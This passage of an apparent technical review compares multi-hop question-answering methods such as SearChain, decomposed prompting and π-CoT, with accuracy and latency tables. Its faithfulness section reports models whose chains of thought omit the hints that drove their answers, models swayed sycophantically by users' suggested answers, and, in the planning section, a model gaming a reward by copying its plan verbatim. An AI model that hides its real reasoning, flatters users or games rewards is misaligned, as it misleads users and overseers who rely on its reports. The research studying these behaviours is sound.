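The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the retrieval system ColBERTv2. Of the eight datasets, four consist of multi-hop questions, two require supplying a missing fact about a person or thing, one requires judging whether a claim is true, and one requires long explanations. The measure for all but the long explanations was cover exact match, which is more lenient than exact match because it counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer anywhere.

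Among the methods in the comparison were self-ask, in which the model poses and answers one follow-up question at a time, and DSP, a framework that chains model calls and searches together. The results on multi-hop questions, in per cent, were:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 35.04 | 9.46 | 30.41 | 65.83 |
| Self-ask | 40.05 | 14.28 | 39.58 | 67.65 |
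| DSP | 51.97 | 15.83 | 43.52 | 72.41 |
| SearChain | 56.91 | 17.07 | 46.27 | 76.95 |
| SearChain without corrections | 46.11 | 14.70 | 42.67 | 75.98 |
| SearChain without filling gaps | 53.05 | 15.86 | 43.64 | 76.53 |
| SearChain without search | 38.36 | 13.61 | 40.49 | 75.62 |

SearChain had the highest score on all eight datasets, though on the fact-checking set it led by only 0.11 points. It also beat DSP on all eight with Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Its prompts were short, with two worked examples for HotpotQA compared with DSP's 16.

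Correcting the model's answers helps more than filling in missing ones. On HotpotQA, removing the corrections lowers the score by 10.8 points, while removing the gap-filling lowers it by 3.9. The search corrected 20.94% of the steps, filled in 4.50%, and left the model's own answer in the other 74.56%. In most of the steps that the search changed, the model had answered without any sign of doubt, so a method that searched only when the model signaled a need for help would have missed them.

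Xu and colleagues credit part of the gain to planning the whole chain at once. Without search, SearChain scored 38.36% on HotpotQA, compared with 33.95% for self-ask and 34.05% for least-to-most prompting. But it also wrote more steps, averaging 5.06 on four-hop questions from MuSiQue, compared with 2.15 for self-ask. In their examples, the other methods stop when they cannot answer a sub-question, while SearChain rephrases it and continues. The comparison can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the additional attempts.

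SearChain's references were better than those of New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. SearChain attached documents to 2.9 facts per answer on average, and New Bing to 1.1. Three human raters judged the placement of reference marks 80% accurate for SearChain and 45% for New Bing. SearChain could still cite the wrong page. In answering a question about the song "Arizona", it correctly named Kenny Young as the writer, but its reference for Paul Revere, of the band Paul Revere & the Raiders, was a page about the eighteenth-century silversmith and patriot.

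### When retrieval misleads the model

To measure the harm from searching, Xu and colleagues took the questions that the model answered correctly without search and counted how many it got wrong once search was available:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearChain | 6.33% | 6.50% | 12.71% | 5.31% |
| DSP | 14.72% | 14.03% | 24.31% | 9.22% |
| Self-ask | 15.76% | 14.32% | 25.76% | 10.29% |

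SearChain roughly halves the damage. Even so, on 2WikiMultiHopQA it lost about one in eight answers that had been right.

Whether a check like this is worthwhile depends on how good the model already is. Let *A* be the accuracy without search, *s* the share of right answers that the search spoils and *c* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1 - s) + (1 - A)c$$

On HotpotQA, *A* was 38.36% and *s* was 6.33%. For accuracy to reach 56.91%, the search must have fixed about 34% of the wrong answers (*c*). At those rates, the gain disappears once the model is right about 84% of the time without the search, because too few errors are left to make up for the spoiled answers. But the rates would not stay constant. A better model's remaining errors are harder to fix, so *c* probably falls, which lowers the break-even accuracy.

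Some of the "misled" answers may also come from random variation between runs. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when a newer model, Qwen3.5, repeated an identical run, only about half of the first 50 pages it had retrieved turned up again. Giving it a wrong hint changed the pages no more than running it again did. Xu and colleagues do not report how many right answers their model would have lost in a second run without search, so the true rates of harm could be somewhat lower for every method.

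Newer systems still lose some correct answers when they read more. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model answered 6,000 questions, then could request up to two more paragraphs for each and answer again. This turned 211 wrong answers into exact matches but lost 83 existing ones, raising exact match from 54.03% to 56.17%. The 83 were 2.56% of all the initial exact matches, but 6.6% of the 1,260 for which the model requested more text. Not requesting text for those 1,260 would have kept the 83 matches and saved time.

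### What the checks cost in seconds

Xu and colleagues timed SearChain and six other methods. A round here is one exchange between the model and the search system. The last column gives the average score across all eight datasets.

| Method | Input words | Output words | Rounds | Seconds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 450 | 71 | 1 | 6.05 | 48.89 |
| Self-ask | 401 | 63 | 2.19 | 6.63 | 46.73 |
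| ReAct with self-consistency | 938 | 110 | 2.35 | 8.25 | 48.47 |
| SearChain | 390 | 189 | 2.21 | 8.52 | 53.29 |
| DSP | 1,759 | 155 | 2.15 | 10.47 | 50.44 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 622 | 341 | 2.29 | 13.28 | 50.47 |
| Verify-and-Edit | 565 | 307 | 2.40 | 13.90 | 48.88 |

SearChain is 29% slower than self-ask, for 6.6 more points on average, and 41% slower than Plan-and-Solve, for 4.4 more points. "Search-in-the-Chain" is therefore too generous in concluding that the method brings "no significant increase in time consumption". But the paper's table shows that slower methods are not always more accurate, because DSP, Tree-of-Thought and Verify-and-Edit all took longer than SearChain and scored lower.

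The number of rounds explains little of the differences in response time. Self-ask needed more than twice as many rounds as Plan-and-Solve but took only 0.6 seconds longer. Output length accounts for about 90% of the variance across the seven methods, based on a straight-line fit of about 4.9 seconds plus 26 milliseconds per output word. That is roughly 20 milliseconds per token, assuming four tokens to three words. The rate is plausible, though seven averages are few data points for a fit.

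SearChain and self-ask used almost the same number of rounds and input words. Self-ask works through the sub-questions one by one, while SearChain writes them all in the first round and uses later rounds for repairs. Each repair requires rewriting the rest of the chain, so SearChain wrote three times as many words as self-ask, which probably accounts for most of the additional 1.9 seconds. Tree-of-Thought, which explores several alternative lines of reasoning, wrote nearly twice as many words as SearChain.

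DSP fits the pattern less well. It generated fewer words than SearChain but took two seconds longer. Its prompts were more than four times as long, but at the prefill speeds assumed earlier, that should add only a fraction of a second. The rest of the delay remains unexplained, because "Search-in-the-Chain" doesn't break the times down into searching, waiting for the network and generating text.

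Xu and colleagues also report only averages, which don't show how long the slowest questions take. At SearChain's rate of about 86 words per round, a question that uses all five rounds would take around 16 seconds on the fitted line, about twice the average. LlamaIndex's version pauses for half a second before each chain, which would add 1.1 seconds over 2.21 rounds, but Xu and colleagues don't mention whether the code they timed did the same.

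### Retests with later models

Ji, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, compared SearChain with their own method, DEC, on 500 questions per dataset. They used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both from 2024. The table gives cover exact match in per cent:

| Method | Llama, HotpotQA | Llama, 2Wiki | GPT-4o, HotpotQA | GPT-4o, 2Wiki |
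|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 33.00 | 28.00 | 55.00 | 62.00 |
| Single search | 37.24 | 22.61 | 57.00 | 66.50 |
| Self-ask | 35.20 | 44.60 | 53.40 | 72.00 |
| SearChain | 40.16 | 48.60 | 53.80 | 63.40 |
| DEC | 47.19 | 49.18 | 58.52 | 78.51 |

With the small model, SearChain still beats self-ask and a single search. With GPT-4o, it does about as well as chain-of-thought prompting without search, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it falls well behind self-ask. These results would make sense if a fixed checking procedure helps a strong model less than a weak one.

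The retest is not quite fair to SearChain, which read one document per query, while the single search supplied ten. With 500 questions, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. The setup clearly matters, since Xu and colleagues had reached 56.91% on HotpotQA with an older and weaker model than GPT-4o. Still, the results give little reason to use SearChain in its original form with a stronger model.

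Ji and colleagues object to answering first and correcting later. They argue that any answer from memory may be a hallucination (a false answer stated confidently), and that a single one the check misses can make the rest of the chain wrong. DEC therefore writes only the sub-questions in advance. It then searches for the answers in order and rewrites each later sub-question to include the names it has found. The objection seems stronger for small models, because with GPT-4o the best score on HotpotQA, 60.50%, came from GenGround, which also answers first and then corrects itself.

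Better retrieval can also matter more than a better model. *ReSCORE* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a retriever trained for multi-hop questions beat SearChain running on GPT-3.5 by 8.8 points on average.

LlamaIndex's code needs a fix before it can be used to repeat the test, because its correction message has the fields in the wrong order. In the *Jaws* example, the message would give the model "When was the director of *Jaws* born?" as the correct answer for "Steven Spielberg". A capable model might still work out what was meant, but the test would be unfair.

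### The same ideas in trained search agents

SearChain needs no training, only a prompt and a program around it. Much of the work since 2025 instead trains models to run their own searches, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that lead to a right answer. Several parts of SearChain's design reappear in these search agents, though they may have been developed independently.

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained models to list all the sub-questions before searching, so that a partly relevant document would not misdirect later searches. Unlike SearChain's first chain, the plan contains no answers from memory. The researchers compared it with a similar agent without a plan, using 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Planning raised exact match on multi-hop questions for every model, by an average of 5.3 points, or 4.1 points excluding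 one model on which the other agent had failed to train. On single-hop questions, planning never lowered exact match by more than 0.2 points.

To train models to follow their plans, Qian and colleagues rewarded reasoning that shared words with the planned sub-question. Without a cap on this reward, one model learned to copy the plan word for word, and its training collapsed after about 90 steps.

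A fixed plan can also be wrong, so *D²Plan* (2026) has the model revise its plan as evidence comes in. A second agent reads the retrieved documents and passes the model only what is relevant to the current sub-question. Its role partly overlaps with that of SearChain's reader, which instead decides whether to overrule an answer.

*Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly restarts from the faulty step. After finishing an attempt, the model finds where it first went wrong, keeps everything before that point and rewrites the rest. In the paper's example, an agent without this review keeps searching for Aguinaldo when the question is about Quezon, and adding the review redirects the search. The same model writes and reviews the attempts, without a separate reader to score the answers, and training rewards it for choosing good places to cut. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) also restarts from the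 point of failure. It lists the facts that the question requires, labels each as supported or missing, and searches only for the missing ones.

Other researchers have worked on the weakest part of SearChain, the model's judgement of what it does not know. The training method in *SAAS* (2026) tests this by running each question with and without search. If the model can reliably answer without searching, it loses reward for searching. The test continues throughout training, since a question that needs a search early on may not need one later. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a similar method called IKEA, which gives higher rewards for correct answers that took fewer searches. For a model that answers one step at a time, each search it can safely skip removes a retrieval, and often a model call, from the critical path.

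## Compositional decomposition with separate solvers and separate contexts

SearChain divides the work between a language model, a search engine and a reader, but one model still writes the whole chain. Compositional decomposition splits up the reasoning as well. It treats a complex question as a small program, which a controller runs by sending each sub-question to its own solver and combining the results. Each solver can have its own instructions and examples, and needs no context beyond its sub-question.

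### A question as a program

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, compare this arrangement to a software library. A model called the decomposer writes one sub-question at a time and names the solver for it. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes the sub-question on, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and asks for the next one. When the decomposer writes an end marker, the latest answer becomes the final answer. A solver can be a prompt with worked examples, another small program or a tool such as a calculator. (Some other methods translate the whole question into a logic query instead.)

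Their worked task is a harder version of last-letter concatenation. The system has to take the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and join the letters with spaces:

1. The decomposer asks for the words in the name, and a text-splitting solver returns a list of three.
2. The decomposer asks for the letter at position 4 of every word. The controller turns this into three sub-questions, one per word.
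3. GPT-3 was bad at picking out a letter by its position, so the solver for this step is itself a program. It has the text-splitting solver number the letters, as in (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3), (b, 4), and then has another solver read off number 4.
4. A joining solver turns "b", "x" and "o" into "b x o".

Khot and colleagues tested the system on the third letter, which none of their examples used. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% for lists of up to five words, while chain-of-thought prompting got noticeably worse as the lists grew.

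They also ran a control that was missing from the word-list experiments of Zhou and colleagues. One chain-of-thought prompt had the model write out the same procedure in a single reply, including the numbered letters, and this was still less accurate, so writing the steps down can't explain the whole benefit. Both versions made the same kind of error, such as reading "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but separate solvers made fewer. This could be because each solver had more examples of its own small step, or because it had less other text to process. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

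The system needs many calls to reach this accuracy. The decomposer runs once for each sub-question and once more to write the end marker. The smaller program that handles each word does the same for its own sub-questions. Three words take 21 calls in total. If all of them run in sequence, the overhead alone would be 6.3 seconds, at the 0.3 seconds per call assumed earlier. If the controller handles the words at the same time, 11 of the calls must run one after another.

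A program can also call itself. To reverse a list of words, it splits the list in half, reverses each half in the same way and joins the results in the opposite order. The base case is a list of three words, which a chain of thought handles reliably. This allowed davinci-001, a weaker model, to reverse lists that were too long for it with a chain of thought alone. Removing one word at a time worked even better on longer lists, but Khot and colleagues say it takes on the order of *n* calls, against log *n* for halving. Those figures are right for the number of levels but not for the number of calls. With 10 words, halving creates 7 reversal problems on three levels, while removing one word at a time creates 8 on eight levels. So halving saves time mainly when the two halves run in parallel.

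A step can be handed to a tool in the same way. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, the decomposer first writes a sub-question about which company made it. A solver searches a document collection and finds Mack Rides. The next search finds that Mack Rides is from Germany, and a last solver reads all the retrieved documents and answers the original question. With code-davinci-002, this method scored higher than a single search on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA and about the same on HotpotQA.

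The gains on mathematics came mostly from extracting answers more reliably, not from better reasoning. A second model call read the final number out of the chain of thought, which raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, another set of school problems. The baseline used a fixed rule that looked for the words "answer is" and missed answers phrased any other way.

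### Answering sub-questions in isolation

Khot and colleagues separated the solvers to make each step easier to teach. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) were interested in isolating the steps' contexts from one another. They call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so they looked for two signs of unfaithfulness. The model may ignore its written steps, so that damaging them doesn't change the answer, or something in the prompt may sway the model without being mentioned in its reasoning.

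One study compared three methods on questions such as whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. The first was ordinary chain of thought, and the second was decomposition in one context, where the model writes and answers sub-questions within a single reply. The third was factored decomposition, where the model lists sub-questions and answers each one in a fresh context, without the original question or the other sub-questions. The model then updates the list using the new answers and repeats the process until it has enough information to answer the original question. A final call receives the original question and all the sub-answers, and chooses an answer.

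The model was a fine-tuned version of the one behind Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 each from HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). There were four tests of faithfulness:

- **Truncation.** The researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model already gave its eventual answer. The score is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning.
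- **Corruption.** The model added a mistake to one step and rewrote the steps after it. The score is the share of final answers that changed.
- **Suggested answer.** The user mentioned thinking that a particular wrong answer was correct. The score is the loss in accuracy.
- **Always A.** In every worked example in the prompt, the correct choice was A. The score is again the loss in accuracy.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
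|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Points lost to a suggested answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost to "always A" | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 (a gain) |

Given the same example questions, the model scored 79.7% when it answered directly. Writing sub-questions in one context barely reduced accuracy and tripled the effect of a corrupted step, but it made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion, which only answering them in separate contexts reduced. The "always A" results differ little between methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the gain is noise.

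A high corruption score shows that the steps affect the answer, but it also means that a wrong step is more likely to spoil it. Least-to-most prompting had the same weakness when one bad join carried through to the end of a word list.

### What the solver doesn't see

Isolation protects against suggestions because a solver that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" isn't given the user's guess. The protection is incomplete because the calls that write the sub-questions and choose the final answer still include the guess. That may account for the 9.2 points that factored decomposition still lost.

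Answering sub-questions in separate contexts also leaves out useful information. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, got no answer and asked them again without fixing them. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for direct answers with examples.

Missing information can even make a model seem less swayed by users' opinions. In another test, users described their opinions and then asked a related question. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count the higher rate as an improvement in faithfulness, because the model had probably just failed to pass the users' views on to the solvers.

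Later work has found separate contexts useful for checking. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model that drafts an answer, then writes and answers questions to check it. The checks worked better when the model answered the questions without seeing the draft. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that research agents filter search results better in a separate context than in their own history, where they tend to rationalise what they have already done. That test used only 50 queries.

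Isolation is less reliable when the model has to arrange it itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could consult a copy of themselves that hadn't seen the biasing information. They rarely did so spontaneously, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information. The GPT model accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

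Training the bias away has a similar drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models then also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. With isolation, a designer can at least choose which information to withhold.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on one, so the evidence on whether its result holds for these models is indirect.

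The original problem remains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint that had driven their answer, with faithfulness as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more encouraging study, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts but used only one kind of hint. The training method may also matter. According to *RFEval* (2026), adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning consistently lowered faithfulness in both model families tested.

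Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, tests like these overstate how often chains of thought are unfaithful.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) comes closest to testing decomposition. Its experiment prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to break down the key indicators one by one in 100 sentiment-classification examples. The score for how much the answer depended on individual steps rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The 2023 results showed the same trade-off with a much smaller loss of accuracy. However, the 2026 experiment covered one small task in a single context, so it provides little evidence about isolation.

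The evidence on accuracy is better. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models hand-checked sub-questions, either all in one context or each in a separate context. Averaged over six multi-hop datasets, GPT-5.1 gained 0.3 points when the sub-questions shared a context and lost 3.7 when they were separated. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.6 and lost 3.1. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, gained about 11 points either way. GPT-5.1 could also reason before answering in the baseline, so it could have split up the question on its own.

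For both stronger models, isolation therefore lowers scores by almost 4 points compared with running the same plan in one context, about as much as in 2023. The plans were correct, so bad splitting can't be the cause. One likely cause is ambiguity. A sub-question about Paul Revere, read on its own, could refer to the musician or the silversmith.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest using decomposition to detect errors instead. Their system declines to answer when the decomposed answer differs from the ordinary one. On one dataset, this caught 90% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The check can't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer with both methods, and GPT-5.1 did this more often on harder questions. The check takes four calls and 5.6 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, or 6.4 calls and 5.9 times as many tokens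 with isolated sub-questions.

### Right sub-answers, wrong final answer

Even when every sub-answer is right, the model has to combine them. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested this by supplying two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position, Chief of Protocol. The researchers removed questions that the models could answer without both documents.

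Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025, answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the whole in up to 18% of cases. That figure needs some care:

- It is a share of the wrongly answered questions, so it can't be compared directly with the compositionality gap, which has a different denominator.
- The 18% comes from Chinese questions with two Chinese documents. When other languages were involved, the highest average was 11%, for English questions.

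With Chinese questions and documents in mixed languages, the model failed only the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where its final answer was right. The document with the bridge entity still influenced those answers, so the model wasn't simply guessing. It seems to have used the information without being able to state it when asked.

Meng and colleagues tried two remedies for the questions where the model had both sub-answers right. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly. The other remedy used three prompts. The first contained the first sub-question, the second contained the second sub-question with the first answer inserted, and the third contained the original question with both sub-questions and their answers. This method raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 7.16% to 39.77%.

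Some of that rise was to be expected, because the model had already failed these questions and even a plain second attempt would fix a few. The advantage over a chain of thought is more informative, since both methods were tested on the same failed questions. But the sub-questions came from the dataset, so Meng and colleagues present the method as an upper bound, not as something to deploy. In real use, a model would have to write the sub-questions first, so a two-hop question would take four calls in sequence.

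### A small model as the decomposer

In 2022, Khot and colleagues found that a model with 11 billion parameters could answer sub-questions well, but that only models the size of GPT-3 could write them reliably in the required format. In *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024), Wu, Bai and colleagues showed that smaller models can be trained to write them. They reasoned that splitting "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into sub-questions takes only an understanding of the text, while answering it takes knowledge, which is harder to fit into a small model.

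They used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's output. The large model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the small one was Vicuna-13B. The decomposer writes up to three sub-questions, and one further call answers them all and then the original question. The table shows the score in per cent, which is F1 for DROP and accuracy for the others:

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
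|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, distilled | GPT-3.5 | 67.02 | 55.19 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, distilled | 48.98 | 13.37 | 31.2 |

The distilled decomposer does about as well as the model it learned from, but the distilled solver does much worse. The decomposer also transfers better. A decomposer trained on reading questions and their correct answers scored 63.15% when it split mathematics problems, while a solver trained the same way scored 11.30%. The small model can't do both jobs, though, because training it as a decomposer reduced its own accuracy at solving GSM8K problems from 28.35% to 5.99%.

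A good decomposer seems to matter less when the solver is strong. Replacing the untrained Vicuna decomposer with a distilled one added 9.5 points on GSM8K when GPT-3.5 was the solver, but only 3 points when GPT-4 was.

The savings depend on how much of the cost goes into splitting the question. On GSM8K, where the solver accounts for most of the cost, the estimate fell 17%, from $0.76 to $0.63. On DROP, it fell 40%, from $1.69 to $1.02. These estimates are rough because Wu and colleagues scaled OpenAI's price down by the ratio of the two models' sizes, and the size of GPT-3.5 was a guess.

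Planning all the steps in advance also saved tokens. Self-ask, which doesn't plan ahead, used 3.96 times as many input tokens on Bamboogle and 2.32 times as many on GSM8K, and was slightly less accurate on both. A decomposer can also ask fewer questions. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) describes a decomposer trained for specialist quantitative questions, where a single well-chosen supporting question worked better than detailed guidance.

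### Calls on the critical path

The table compares these designs on the *Jaws* and *Alien* question. It uses the original example's timing assumptions and allows 35 tokens for each planning step. Independent calls run in parallel where the design permits.

| Design | Calls | Calls on the critical path | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought, with or without sub-questions | 1 | 1 | 3.8 s |
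| One planning call, then one call for all the answers | 2 | 2 | 4.8 s |
| One planning call, then isolated solvers level by level | 6 | 4 | 4.0 s |
| Factored decomposition, with the list updated after each level | 8 | 6 | 6.0 s |
| Decomposed prompting, one sub-question at a time | 11 | 11 | 11.0 s |

Factored decomposition is slower than the fixed plan because the model revises its list twice. In decomposed prompting, the decomposer runs before every sub-question and once more at the end. The controller's loop over list items would shorten decomposed prompting's response time. A small decomposer speeds up only the planning call, so it could cut the two-call design's 4.8 seconds by at most 1 second.

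*Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for the level-by-level design. A planner writes a graph of self-contained sub-questions, and the system sends each level as one parallel batch to solvers that never see the whole problem. Each new context needs its own prefill, which can delay the final answer. *SmoothAgent* (2026) hides most of this delay by preparing the new context while the main model is still writing the instruction for it.

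Very long tasks may need separate contexts just to fit the work in. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursive calls with a context of size *S* can solve any problem that takes up to exp(*O*(*S*)) steps, whereas a standard model would need a single context of that exponential length. Recursion saves memory, but the steps still take time to run.

Splitting can also save time if it stops a reasoning model from thinking at length about the whole task. In an example from *D-CORE* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote 1,616 reasoning tokens on a request that required several tool calls. When the researchers substituted three sub-tasks by hand, it wrote 367, 185 and 247 tokens, or 799 in total, and got the right result. At the assumed speeds, this cuts the time from about 33 seconds to 17, not counting the time to split the task or run the tools. This is a single example, so it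 doesn't show how often splitting saves time.

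## Accuracy and response time compared on multi-hop questions

The latencies in the last table are based on assumed speeds. In *π-CoT*, Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured latency for four methods, all using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. They scored accuracy on 500 questions from each of three datasets and timed the first 50 from each, one question at a time.

All three datasets draw on Wikipedia. HotpotQA has two-hop questions that either follow a chain (where was the director of this film born?) or compare two things. 2WikiMultiHopQA also has both types, and some of its questions combine them, such as which of two films has the director who was born later. MuSiQue chains two to four single-hop questions and is usually the hardest of the three.

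### Four ways to gather the evidence

Single retrieval searches once, using the whole question. The model reads the passages that come back, writes a short chain of thought and answers. For the question "When was the director of *Jaws* born?", this works if one search returns passages that name Spielberg as the director and give his birth date.

In self-ask, which Press and colleagues introduced together with the compositionality gap, the model generates a follow-up question ("Who directed *Jaws*?"), software searches for relevant passages, and the model uses them to generate an answer. This repeats until the model generates no more follow-up questions. The model doesn't plan all the questions in advance, so each one can use the results of earlier ones.

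In IRCoT, from Trivedi and colleagues, the model writes one sentence of reasoning, and the software uses that sentence, rather than an explicit sub-question, as the next search query. If the sentence is "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", the search will probably find Spielberg's page. The model then writes its next sentence with the new passages added to the prompt. Because the passages accumulate, IRCoT processed about 62,000 prompt tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 3,500 for single retrieval.

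π-CoT fixes its plan before it searches for anything. It writes the plan in Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s for storing facts and drawing conclusions from them. The plan for the *Jaws* question would be

`director("Jaws", A1), date_of_birth(A1, A2)`

where `A1` and `A2` are unknowns and `A2` is the answer. The method then works as follows:

1. Along with the query, the model writes templates that turn each part of it into an English question or statement.
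2. The software turns the first part into "Who directed *Jaws*?" and searches for it. The model answers from the passages, and the software stores the answer as a Prolog fact.
3. The software puts "Steven Spielberg" in place of `A1` and handles the birth date in the same way.
4. A Prolog interpreter runs the whole query on the stored facts.
5. A last model call receives the question, the passages, the facts in plain English and Prolog's answer. The prompt tells the model to copy Prolog's answer if there is one, and otherwise to work out an answer from the rest.

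Prolog is most useful when a hop has several answers. Wan and colleagues give the example of finding the wife of the werewolf who taught Defence Against the Dark Arts at Hogwarts. The Harry Potter books have seven teachers of that subject, so the software uses a true-or-false question to check whether each one is a werewolf, and keeps only Lupin. A model working in free text would have to keep track of all seven itself.

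### What the extra calls bought

The table gives exact match in per cent, with the average number of model calls per question.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 38.8 | 37.2 | 11.0 | 1 |
| Self-ask | 19.2 | 15.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| IRCoT | 40.4 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| π-CoT | 42.0 | 49.4 | 15.2 | 4.1 to 5.4 |

The next table gives the seconds per question as mean / median / slowest.

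| Dataset | Single retrieval | Self-ask | IRCoT | π-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.8 / 12.6 / 44 | 52.7 / 33.3 / 306 | 112.9 / 86.6 / 320 | 64.8 / 62.1 / 117 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 9.9 / 8.8 / 21 | 448.1 / 56.1 / 5,068 | 198.2 / 88.2 / 2,993 | 65.8 / 62.2 / 94 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 / 8.6 / 28 | 429.2 / 36.5 / 4,854 | 123.0 / 65.5 / 331 | 67.2 / 62.5 / 155 |

On HotpotQA, π-CoT took 50 seconds longer than single retrieval and scored 3.2 points higher, but the difference in score could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.4 to +10.8 points). Its F1 score, which measures word overlap, was 6.6 points higher, and the interval only just included zero, so that gain may be real. But HotpotQA is a weak test of multi-hop methods, because earlier research found that many of its questions can be answered without combining facts.

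π-CoT's extra response time is much easier to justify on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it beat single retrieval by 12.2 points (interval 4.8 to 19.6) and took 56 seconds longer. On MuSiQue, IRCoT had the highest exact match, and its lead over single retrieval was statistically significant. π-CoT scored between the two and did not differ reliably from either.

Exact match also understates accuracy. On HotpotQA, 14.2% of π-CoT's answers counted as wrong only because of their form, such as "Alachua County" where the reference answer was "Alachua".

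Part of π-CoT's benefit comes from finding evidence that a single search misses. For 120 of the 500 HotpotQA questions, a single search found none of the passages that the dataset marks as evidence. π-CoT's separate searches found at least one of them for 37 of those 120 questions. On MuSiQue, they did so for 89 of the 279 questions where a single search found none. When π-CoT found none of the marked passages either, most of its advantage disappeared. The number of hops didn't predict where π-CoT would do better than IRCoT.

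A better search engine can provide some of the same benefit as breaking questions into steps. The main experiments searched 20 million short passages by keyword. Wan and colleagues also tested a retriever that searches by similarity of meaning, on collections of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 passages. In that test, single retrieval scored 61.2% on HotpotQA, slightly above π-CoT's 60.3%, but π-CoT still led on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 71.1% to 58.3%. Since the collections were also much smaller, the change from the main results can't all be due to the retriever.

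### Where the minute goes

π-CoT's 64.8 seconds on HotpotQA divide into 23.4 for writing the plan, 30.6 for the hops and 10.8 for the final call. The plan alone took longer than single retrieval needed for a complete answer.

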